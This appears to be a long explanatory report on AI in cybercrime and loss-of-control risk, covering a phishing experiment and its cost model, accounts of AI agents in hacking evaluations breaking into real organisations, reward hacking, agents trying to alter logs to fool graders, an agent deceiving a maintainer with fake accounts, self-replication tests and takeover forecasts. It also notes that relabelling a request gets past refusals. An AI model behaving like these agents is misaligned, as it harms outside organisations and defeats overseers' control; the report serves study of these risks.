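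### The experiment behind the 54% figure

Controlled studies can measure effects of AI that crime statistics can't, because researchers know exactly who used it. In the most widely quoted result, 54% of people clicked on a link in an AI-written phishing email, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*).

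The researchers recruited 101 people around universities, offered each a $5 gift card or donation, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. The participants gave their university and field of work, and didn't know the study was about phishing. An AI tool then searched the web for information about each person in the AI groups and wrote them a personalized email. The search found accurate and useful information in 88% of cases and picked the wrong person in 4%.

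| Email | Share who clicked | People (worked out from the percentages) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic control email | 12% | 3 of 26 |
| Written by human experts | 54% | 13 of 24 |
| Written by AI alone | 54% | 14 of 26 |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% | 14 of 25 |

The 12% group received a reworked spam email. Heiding and colleagues had started with spam from their own inboxes, but email programs kept blocking it, so they changed the text until it got through. The final version mentioned a research seminar but included little else specific to the recipient.

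The gap between 54% and 12% therefore shows the advantage of a relevant email over a generic one, not of AI over people, because the human experts also reached 54%. The experts sent everyone in their group the same email about research opportunities. The AI wrote a different email for each person and got no more clicks, although its recipients were more likely to say that the personal details had made them trust the email.

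The groups were also small. The margin of error on the difference between AI and the human experts is about 28 percentage points either way, so either could be considerably better. The gap between both of them and the control email is too large to be due to chance, but it may not apply to other people, because these participants had signed up for emails and were mostly offered research work that suited them. Only 60 of the 101 participants claimed their gift or clicked, so some may never have read the email, in which case the click rates among those who did would be higher.

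An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers suggests that AI had improved at phishing. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 30 to 44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69 to 79% for emails that people wrote using an expert method. A year later, AI and human experts had equal click rates. But the human experts' rate had fallen by at least 15 percentage points, so differences between the experiments account for part of the change.

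*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked participants to rate how suspicious they found AI-written emails and real phishing emails. This is safer than testing phishing on unsuspecting people, but someone studying an email for an experiment is probably more alert than someone clearing an inbox at work.

### What AI adds for an attacker

If AI is only about as persuasive as an expert, its main advantage is cost. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research one person and write an email by hand. Their tool did it for about four cents. They estimated an attacker's hourly profit, which can be written like this:

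profit per hour = n × (p × q × m − c) − w

Here n is the number of emails per hour, p is the probability that the recipient clicks, q is the probability that a click leads to a payment, m is the payment, c is the cost of each email, and w is what the attacker could earn per hour in an ordinary job. Each AI email took one minute of the attacker's time, so n is 60. With m set at $136, q at 2.35% and w at the average American hourly wage of $34.55, the profit is about $66 an hour. A human expert who spent 30 minutes on each email would send two an hour and lose about $31. The probability of a click is almost the same in both cases, so nearly all the difference comes from n.

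This calculation underestimates the human expert's earnings. In the experiment, one email went to the whole group, so 30 minutes of work covered 24 people. At that rate of 48 people an hour, the expert would make about $48 an hour, not far below what AI would make. AI's advantage grows when the targets have too little in common for one email to suit them all.

The values are also uncertain. Heiding and colleagues had no data on q, the share of clicks on phishing links that lead to a payment, so they used the sales rates of legitimate online businesses. If q is 0.6%, the low end of their range, the AI attacker loses $11 an hour at American wages. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money. They valued the work of building the tool, which an attacker would have to do first, at about $16,000. At Russian wages, an attacker would need roughly 2,900 to 54,000 targets to recover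 that cost, depending on q.

The experiment measures what specialists can automate, not how much AI helps a beginner. Several of the people involved had studied phishing for years, and the team spent about 260 hours on the tool. However, most models refused to write a "phishing email" but would write the same thing when asked for an "email". This suggests that beginners could benefit too, since the safeguard is easy to get around.

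Researchers also can't use phishing results to estimate how much AI helps hackers, because a click is only the start of a break-in. To measure that, they need to give AI to some people at random, withhold it from others, and have both groups attempt the same attack. They should test beginners and professionals separately, since AI may give a beginner a new ability but only save a professional time. Asking hackers how much AI helps them wouldn't be enough, because they could misjudge it as badly as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did.

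Defenders can use AI too, so an attacker's gain in a laboratory may not last outside it. In a separate test, Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 15%, which would be too high for the filter to be useful in a busy office.

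### Ordinary methods

Some security professionals, including Google's John Hultquist, say that attackers still succeed mostly by ordinary means. Much of the evidence on fraud supports this view. Custer's father received a convincing warning about his credit card, with genuine links and the last four digits of his card number. The only false detail was the phone number. WMAR reports that investigators found fraudsters' playbook written on a whiteboard in a Cambodian scam centre.

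Fraud also needs equipment and people. Criminals use "SIM farms", racks of devices that each hold hundreds of SIM cards, to send messages and open accounts in bulk. Europol believes most online fraud now relies on these farms. In October 2025, police arrested a group whose service had helped customers create more than 49 million online accounts. According to the FBI, much of the investment fraud against Americans comes from criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to work as scammers. Because they use forced labour, AI may save these organisations less money than it would save a business that pays wages.

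The evidence against this view is that AI can increase the scale and speed of ordinary methods. A tool that researches a target and writes a personal email for four cents lets criminals phish far more people, and a system like exploit_agent can attack known software flaws before many organisations have installed the fixes.

The two positions are compatible, and Hultquist holds both. Attackers' reliance on old methods is some comfort to organisations, because installing software updates promptly and checking unusual payments a second time still work against AI-assisted attacks. But that reliance doesn't show that AI adds little harm, since most of the harm from fraud comes from its volume.

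### How much of the loss AI causes

Estimating the losses that AI causes requires knowing how much money criminals stole with AI's help and how much of it they would have stolen anyway. Nobody has measured either amount. If AI raises a criminal's takings by a fraction u, it causes u ÷ (1 + u) of the total. For example, if AI raises takings from $100 to $125, it causes $25 of the $125, or 20%. If AI doubles the takings, it causes half of them.

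The table applies this to the FBI's figures for 2025. The top row shows the result if criminals used AI only in the cases where the complaint mentions it, and the bottom row shows the result if they used it in half of all crime by value.

| Losses in crimes that used AI | AI raised takings by a quarter | AI doubled takings |
|---|---|---|
| $893 million | $179 million | $447 million |
| $10.4 billion | $2.1 billion | $5.2 billion |

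The highest estimate is 29 times the lowest, though both start from the same complaints. The FBI's $893 million could be higher or lower than the actual harm AI causes, because it leaves out crimes in which nobody noticed the AI but includes money that criminals would have stolen without AI.

Unreported crime widens the range. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) gives an estimate of online fraud losses about seven times those reported to the FBI. If AI accounted for the same share of unreported crime, every figure in the table would be about seven times as high.

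Better data could narrow the range. When police seize a scam centre's computers, they could record whether the staff used AI and for which tasks, and compare the centre's takings before and after it adopted AI. Researchers would learn more about AI's contribution from even a few dozen such cases than from many more complaints by people who never saw the scammers' tools.

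## Break-ins by AI systems that no attacker directed

In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' systems without anyone telling them to. The break-ins began in tests of how well models can hack. The testers wanted the agents to attack practice targets, but the agents went on to attack real ones.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI tested two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Chan and colleagues put the number of agents at roughly 1,200, each of which had to work alone and without open access to the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers to see the models' full ability.

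Some agents looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks. They got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions, and broke in. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They went from running code on one machine to having administrator rights over whole groups of machines in under 13 hours. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions and that the agents reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no sign that tampered software had gone out to its users.

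The agents shared passwords, tools and findings on a message board they had improvised inside a JFrog program, which OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages. The habit went back to May, when an agent in training couldn't find a file and left a note asking others to upload it. An OpenAI team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access later that month. On 27 June an alert led staff to the board again, but they advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the JFrog program, so it shut that copy down and closed the gaps it knew about. OpenAI resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and agents got back on the internet the next day through a flaw that nobody had known about.

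Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents and stopped the test, and it disclosed this a day later (OpenAI, 2026). By then its agents had been reaching the internet for about 12 days. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and running the research model altogether.

OpenAI attributes the break-in to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there.

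Training had also rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program instead gained access to the original and handed in a copy, which earned it full credit. OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the research model and found that cheating had become more common as the runs went on.

Some agents also tried to erase or alter records of their work so that the automated grader wouldn't detect the cheating. They described these attempts openly in their written reasoning. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read, and it found little evidence that agents tried to fool human reviewers.

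### Anthropic's four incidents

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had also broken into real organisations. Anthropic had found three incidents among about 141,000 test runs. In August it found a fourth, which had happened the previous January, and then searched 481 million records without finding another as serious.

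In each case Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Claude was told it had no internet access, but Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises, had left a connection open by mistake. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the same kind of mistake gave OpenAI's models internet access in Irregular's tests. Two of the organisations that Claude entered had not noticed the intrusion until Anthropic told them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

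The four models behaved differently, as Anthropic described in a longer assessment on 9 September:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts after concluding that it was on a complete replica of the internet. It stopped when it worked out that the accounts were real, though in most reruns from the same point it carried on.
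- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried to abort the task and couldn't.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used a login leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic had originally called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. In September it withdrew that explanation and blamed "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Its researchers had found that separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown the same evidence one piece at a time, without the rest of the task. They also replayed the incident with stronger hints that the target was real, but Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour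 until the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the exercise.

### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in July. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across ten of the runs.

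In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it could reach its practice target through a real open-source project. It submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to press for approval. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* describes how Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, warned the project's maintainer. The agent altered the code to look harmless and argued with him, using a second account to support the first. Demir didn't realise he was arguing with an AI system and began to doubt himself. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it.

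AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert and found no resulting harm. It notes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented the agents from succeeding.

In some runs, the instructions had misled the agent into concluding that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. This can't fully explain the attacks on outsiders, because agents also carried them out in runs where they had everything they needed.

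In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation. They edited the agent's summary of its own work, adding as many as 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5, when asked, usually said that the attack would harm someone and was out of bounds. But it went ahead with the attack in every replay they observed, including those with all 16 additions.

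A section that said not to attack worked much better, stopping Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true failure rate could be from about 3% to 31%. The contrast suggests that a direct prohibition affects the model more than knowledge of the harm does. Direct prohibitions are a weak safeguard for open-ended work, because nobody can list every forbidden action in advance.

### Early loss of control or poor security

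Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also disclosed unwanted behaviour by their agents, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The three best-documented investigations differ in ways that matter for how to interpret them:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got past the controls | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
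| Agents working together | Extensively | No | In some runs |
| Deception | Of automated graders | None found | Of a maintainer and other outsiders |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, up to seven months later | AISI, within days |

Some researchers see early signs of loss of control. SecurityWeek's *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reports that experts increasingly find it plausible that AI could break away and pursue its own agenda. Chan and colleagues cite the Hugging Face break-in as an example of how AI systems could escape their intended environments. They warn that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' computers and form networks that are hard to contain.

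Others, including the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade and the computer scientist Vishal Misra, attribute the break-ins to poor security around systems that did what their training had taught them to do. On this view, the remedy is mostly better engineering, and talk of AI breaking free distracts from who failed to secure the systems.

None of the incidents was a full loss of control. OpenAI failed to restrain its agents for days, but it could shut them down once it understood what was happening, and so could AISI. The investigations also found no evidence that the agents had an agenda of their own, since they were all trying to finish the exercise. That is only partly reassuring, because the argument that people could lose control of AI doesn't require a hostile goal. It can rest on a badly specified goal, such as the one an agent is already pursuing when it deceives a stranger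 to pass a test.

The security explanation has strong support. Anthropic thinks its incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet, as intended. OpenAI missed or misjudged several warnings. It later found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and tools that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

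But poor security can't explain why some models attacked and others didn't under the same conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44. These runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts left by earlier agents. Anthropic's replays, which started from one point in the transcript, avoid this problem. In these replays, Mythos 5 launched the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

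The claim that the systems did what their training had taught them fits OpenAI's findings better than Anthropic's. OpenAI identified specific exercises that had rewarded cheating. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training records, but the bias didn't become more common during training, and the company couldn't identify a single cause. AISI had also studied cheating in hacking tests that July, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models cheated, in 7.8 to 14.1% of runs. AISI found no clear link between cheating and a model's capability, and concluded that training methods mattered a great deal.

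If training causes the problem, developers may be able to fix it. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, the original model took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 did so about 30% of the time. Some of this progress may not carry over to real use. Järviniemi and colleagues saw no attacks by the newer Opus 5.5, but they think this may be partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test.

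The two readings therefore conflict less than they seem to. If the agents did what their training had taught them, then developers had rewarded behaviour they didn't want without noticing. People still disagree about whether better containment would be enough. The best evidence that it wouldn't be comes from OpenAI in early July, when agents found a new way out within a day of returning to work. That evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI had left in place a shared service that it has since removed from that environment.

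Anthropic's tests of its monitors are consistent with this. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reviews written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claims about a simulation led that monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

All three organisations were investigating their own tests, and Anthropic's first explanation lasted less than six weeks. Fortune (2026) noted that an important detail of the Hugging Face break-in did not come out until a week after OpenAI's first statement. METR has been reviewing the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents with access to internal records, and AISI has given METR the transcripts from its own test.

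### Self-spreading AI in the laboratory

On 12 October Anthropic published a test of whether AI models could copy themselves from one cheap household device to another. Such a program would resemble a computer worm, which spreads between machines by itself, but it would carry an AI model and could adapt to unfamiliar devices. It would be hard to eliminate because it could not be shut down from one central point. Geo.tv's *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) recounts that the report came after Amodei warned that AI could take over much of the internet.

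Anthropic demonstrated parts of the process separately. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, a small open-weight model set up a working AI service on eight of nine types of hardware. Another model ran across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. In a network of eight simulated devices, the much larger GLM-5.2 installed a model on all eight in four of five trials and on seven in the fifth.

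GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the simulated devices, so it ran elsewhere and installed a much smaller model on them instead of copying itself. Anthropic had also deliberately left the devices unprotected. None of the other open-weight models Anthropic tested, including those small enough to spread this way, could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

Speed is another limit. The 15 boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second, so they would need about 15 days to write the 500,000 tokens that Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. Kimwolf, the network of hijacked devices on which Anthropic based its estimates, had more than two million devices at its peak. Two million boxes running at the same speed would produce about 4.5 billion tokens a day, less than 0.05% of what OpenAI's computers can produce. Such a swarm could do damage, but it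 would be poorly suited to developing a better AI model. Anthropic suggests the swarm might get around this limit by breaking into data centres.

Anthropic estimates that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate (Gupta, 2026, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns*). Anthropic calls its estimate of how far and fast they could spread rough because it is based on one type of device and one earlier network. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the work an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo.tv. Jessica Ji of CSET considered the scenario worth studying but said nobody knows how likely it is.

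A person could also release such a program on purpose, which would be misuse. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, was not surprised by the research, but he considers people who use AI to improve their hacking the biggest current threat, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026).

### What the incidents bear on

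None of these events involved an AI improving itself. The closest case was in OpenAI's training runs, although people designed and ran them. Agents that broke the rules during those runs earned rewards, and the rewards shaped the model that later broke into Hugging Face.

The incidents also bear on whether people can supervise agents that do AI research, which is a different part of the argument about self-improvement. OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's own research systems and, on 19 July, gained administrator rights over some of the machines. Agents that build future models will work in similar surroundings and face many tasks that are very hard or, through someone's mistake, impossible. OpenAI's agents were most likely to break the rules on such tasks. If an agent cheats on a test used to decide how to train the next model, the error could pass into that model.

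No one knows how often this would happen. The first three incidents that Anthropic found involved six of about 141,000 runs, or one in 23,500. In AISI's test, the rate was one in 12. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because most of the runs that Anthropic searched may never have had a working connection, but the gap shows how much the rate depends on the model, its task and its access. AISI (2026) thinks the problem matters beyond testing because people increasingly give agents long tasks without supervising them.

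The incidents are also evidence about misuse. Case reports offer little evidence of what the most capable models could do for an attacker, but the Hugging Face break-in gives some indication because the agents ran with reduced safeguards and without human direction. OpenAI expects attackers to adopt groups of cooperating agents and advises companies to treat this as a near-term threat. A criminal might not match the result, since OpenAI gave some agents far more computing power per task than its customers can buy. The software developer Simon Willison argues that unequal access to the best models makes it harder to secure software.

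## Expert forecasts, public worry and the claim of distraction

No AI takeover has happened, so public argument about one relies heavily on what experts expect. An expert's belief adds evidence if the expert has seen data that others haven't or has a record of accurate forecasts, but it adds little if it rests on the same trends and break-ins that everyone else has read about.

### Twenty-five researchers on automated AI research

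Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and five worked at other companies or nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

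This doesn't mean that 80% of AI researchers think so. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven accepted. They found some of the invitees by searching for papers with terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and others at workshops on related subjects. They also looked for dissenters, but someone who dismisses the whole subject probably wouldn't have agreed to discuss it for an hour.

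The 20 were not all predicting an intelligence explosion. The interviews concerned AI systems that "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models, which today's agents already do. In 16 interviews, the researcher expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical limits, such as a shortage of compute or data. At least 11 of the 20 must therefore have ranked automated research among the worst risks while doubting that it would lead to an explosion. Only two researchers clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

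Their reasons for worrying explain this combination. Eighteen participants thought automated research would amplify all the other risks of AI, which would include misuse. Seventeen feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Either could happen even if progress did not keep accelerating by itself.

Most participants expected models to become very good at coding first, then to take over parts of research, and finally to run whole projects. They disagreed about how hard the last step is. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Fifteen participants, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. METR's tests of judgment in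 November 2026 fit that expectation.

People inside the companies attributed the divide to their experience of watching earlier objections to rapid progress turn out to be false. They also said their leaders encouraged talk about recursive self-improvement, whereas one PhD student said that academics who raise it risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". More sceptical participants pointed out that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. Believers also tend to leave universities for these companies. Agreement among company researchers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent researchers. Company researchers have the advantage of seeing unreleased models, but first-hand experience misled the programmers in METR's 2025 trial.

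Some of the expectations can already be checked. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves and a fifth expected public release (the paper's abstract gives a higher figure for the first group, 17 of 25). Anthropic has since done some of both, as it sells very capable models but in November had a clearly stronger one that it hadn't released. One participant suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. A year later, Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain, but only in informal Slack polls.

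### Forecasts with a deadline

Broader assessments are less dramatic than the best-known individual forecasts. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite an older survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) summarises the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found early signs of the relevant abilities in current systems but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. Neither says when a catastrophe might happen, which makes them hard to test. Several people and companies did name dates in the autumn of 2026:

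| Source | Made in | What could happen | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October | Small models can copy themselves from device to device on their own | End of 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | September | A swarm of agents can take over the internet | March to September 2027 |
| Paul Christiano | November | "High risk" of an AI takeover | November 2029 |
| Evan Hubinger | September | More than 10% chance that AI kills all humans | September 2036 |

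Amodei wrote that a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, "could be capable" of taking over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a claim about what could be possible, not a prediction that it will happen. It wouldn't be refuted if no such attack had happened by September 2027, because developers might be able to build such a swarm without anyone having built or released one. Amodei also hopes to change the outcome. In November he rejected the idea that AI's risks have fixed odds, and argued that they depend on what developers and governments choose to do. If companies slow down and nothing happens, he could credit the warning while his critics dismiss it as unnecessary.

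A better check would be to test the ability directly, by releasing agents into a large closed network with working defences and measuring how much of it they capture and how long they hold it. Researchers would first have to agree on what share of the devices counts as a takeover, since Amodei didn't specify a threshold.

Anthropic's own projection can be tested sooner than Amodei's forecast. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), it concerns models with 30 billion parameters (the numerical settings inside a model) or fewer, which couldn't yet copy themselves reliably from start to finish. Anyone with the same test network could try again in January with the best small model available. A success would confirm the projection but only a small part of Amodei's forecast, because Anthropic had removed some security measures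 for its tests and didn't demonstrate self-replication through commercial data centres.

People could also wrongly declare the forecast confirmed. In November, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that a technology contact suspected superintelligence was responsible, though Mullin was 98% certain that the outages weren't cyberattacks. The causes turned out to be a router installation, a shortage of network capacity and a software bug. Testing Amodei's claim fairly would require technical evidence from the affected systems, however bad the outage looked.

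### Christiano's three years

Christiano helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots, led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) reproduces lectures he gave in Toronto, in which he defined a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth. Anyone trying to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. Few people would dispute that such a takeover had happened, so his forecast has a clearer endpoint than Amodei's.

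The probability is less clear. Christiano said he had no quantitative model or comparable past events to count, and that any number is a subjective opinion. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but hoped it would be much lower because they won't. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) adds that in September he had estimated a 4% chance of catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three. "High risk" in November may mean that his estimate had risen, or that he considers 15% very high for an event of this kind.

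He has also put a one-in-three chance on there being, on the current path, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, according to the interviewer's summary quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026). Like Amodei's, this is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and the chance that AI would actually do it could be much lower.

Three years without an AI takeover would be weak evidence about whose forecast was right. If one person puts the chance of a takeover in that period at 15% and another puts it at 1%, its absence would favour the 1% forecast by 0.99 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.2 to 1. Even if the higher forecast were 50%, the ratio would be only about 2 to 1. A takeover would favour the 15% forecast over the 1% forecast by 15 to 1, but it would then be too late to act on that evidence.

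The steps that are supposed to come before a takeover are more useful to check. Christiano expects AI to speed up AI research as it has sped up mathematics, where he thinks October 2026 brought more progress than the previous decade. He cautions that machine learning is "messier" than mathematics and more limited by compute, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). In two months, he raised his probability that the acceleration will sustain itself from 50% to about two-thirds, based on data in which he has little confidence. If METR repeated its assessment of Anthropic in late 2027 and found no further speed-up, that would count against his reasoning long before the 2029 deadline.

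Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his figure of more than 10% while responding to Jacob Coxon's resignation. He said he was concerned about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement and described the risk from current models as low. In *Will AI kill us all within the next decade?*, written for the security company Malwarebytes, Arntz (2026) calls the figure a personal assessment and neither endorses nor dismisses it. That seems right, because Hubinger's statement includes no calculation that outsiders could check.

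### What security professionals expect

Security and computing experts mostly think AI is unlikely to take over the internet. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra of Columbia University points out that the internet is made up of many networks, with millions of routers from different makers running different software, so an attacker has no central control point or single operating system to target. John Thickstun of Cornell University adds that AI agents would need huge amounts of computing power, and that the necessary chips are scarce.

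Thickstun also named evidence that would change his mind, which few participants in this debate do. In a comment published by the Associated Press on 23 September, he said the fear would feel more realistic if there were theoretical evidence that models could copy themselves to other systems. Anthropic published its replication tests less than three weeks later. The tests address only part of his objection, because his main point was that the smartest models need whole data centres, and the model that spread in the tests was much smaller.

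Experts who read the tests disagreed about them. In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026), Ciaran Martin, who had accused Anthropic of exaggeration, said that running a small model on cheap televisions isn't a security crisis. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried that a self-copying program could improvise new ways to break into devices.

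Moshe Vardi of Rice University told CBS News that an attack could be a disaster at a much smaller scale than the whole internet, and that he worries most about an industrial accident caused by an out-of-control AI. Large companies can strengthen their defences fairly quickly, but schools, hospitals and water systems may need years. They can take little comfort from Misra's argument about diversity, because a hospital can lose its own network while the rest of the internet works normally.

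Security practitioners make forecasts too. In ITPro's *AI risk decoded*, Mark Molyneux of the data-protection company Commvault doesn't expect an all-powerful intelligence in the next 12 months but does expect a significant acceleration in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Another practitioner, Daryl Flack, warns against treating demonstrations under controlled conditions as proof that AI is about to operate at scale beyond human control. Molyneux's forecast is no easier to score than Amodei's because he didn't say how many more attacks would count as significant.

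These experts know much more than most AI researchers about how networks fail and recover, but that knowledge doesn't settle how AI ability will develop. Their objections mostly concern present models and present computing needs, while Amodei and Christiano are extrapolating a trend in AI ability.

### The distraction claim in its critics' words

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The next month, *Nature* published an editorial telling people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Big bang, low bar*, the editorial called talk of existential risk fearmongering and asked for serious discussion of actual risks and action to contain them. A week later, a Washington Post article described the danger as "purely hypothetical" and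 quoted critics who found it closer to religion than research.

The critics' argument has three parts. The harms they care about have already happened to identifiable people, whereas extinction depends on abilities that AI may never have. Attention is limited, so dramatic stories about the future crowd out coverage of these harms and action against them. These stories also suit technology companies by making their products seem immensely powerful and drawing attention away from what the companies are doing now.

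Before the 2023 debate, people interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had already warned that stories about superintelligence might distract from the pressing issues of the day, partly because such stories are vivid and easy to tell. The UK House of Lords later called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they mustn't distract policymakers, though it added that catastrophic risks can't be ruled out. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts this and argues that wealthy countries' focus on extinction neglects people who already suffer, especially in the global South.

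*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the causal steps in the claim of distraction. One proposed step is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harm. The paper argues for a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment and the investment then made more people worry about existential risk. Even if the talk did bring in money, more investment wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harm.

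### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about AI catastrophe makes people less worried about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks. Others read about immediate risks or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the result.

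Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. If the distraction claim were true of individuals, people who had read about existential risk would give immediate harms lower ratings than the control group did. The differences from the control group were:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
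|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (scale of 1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
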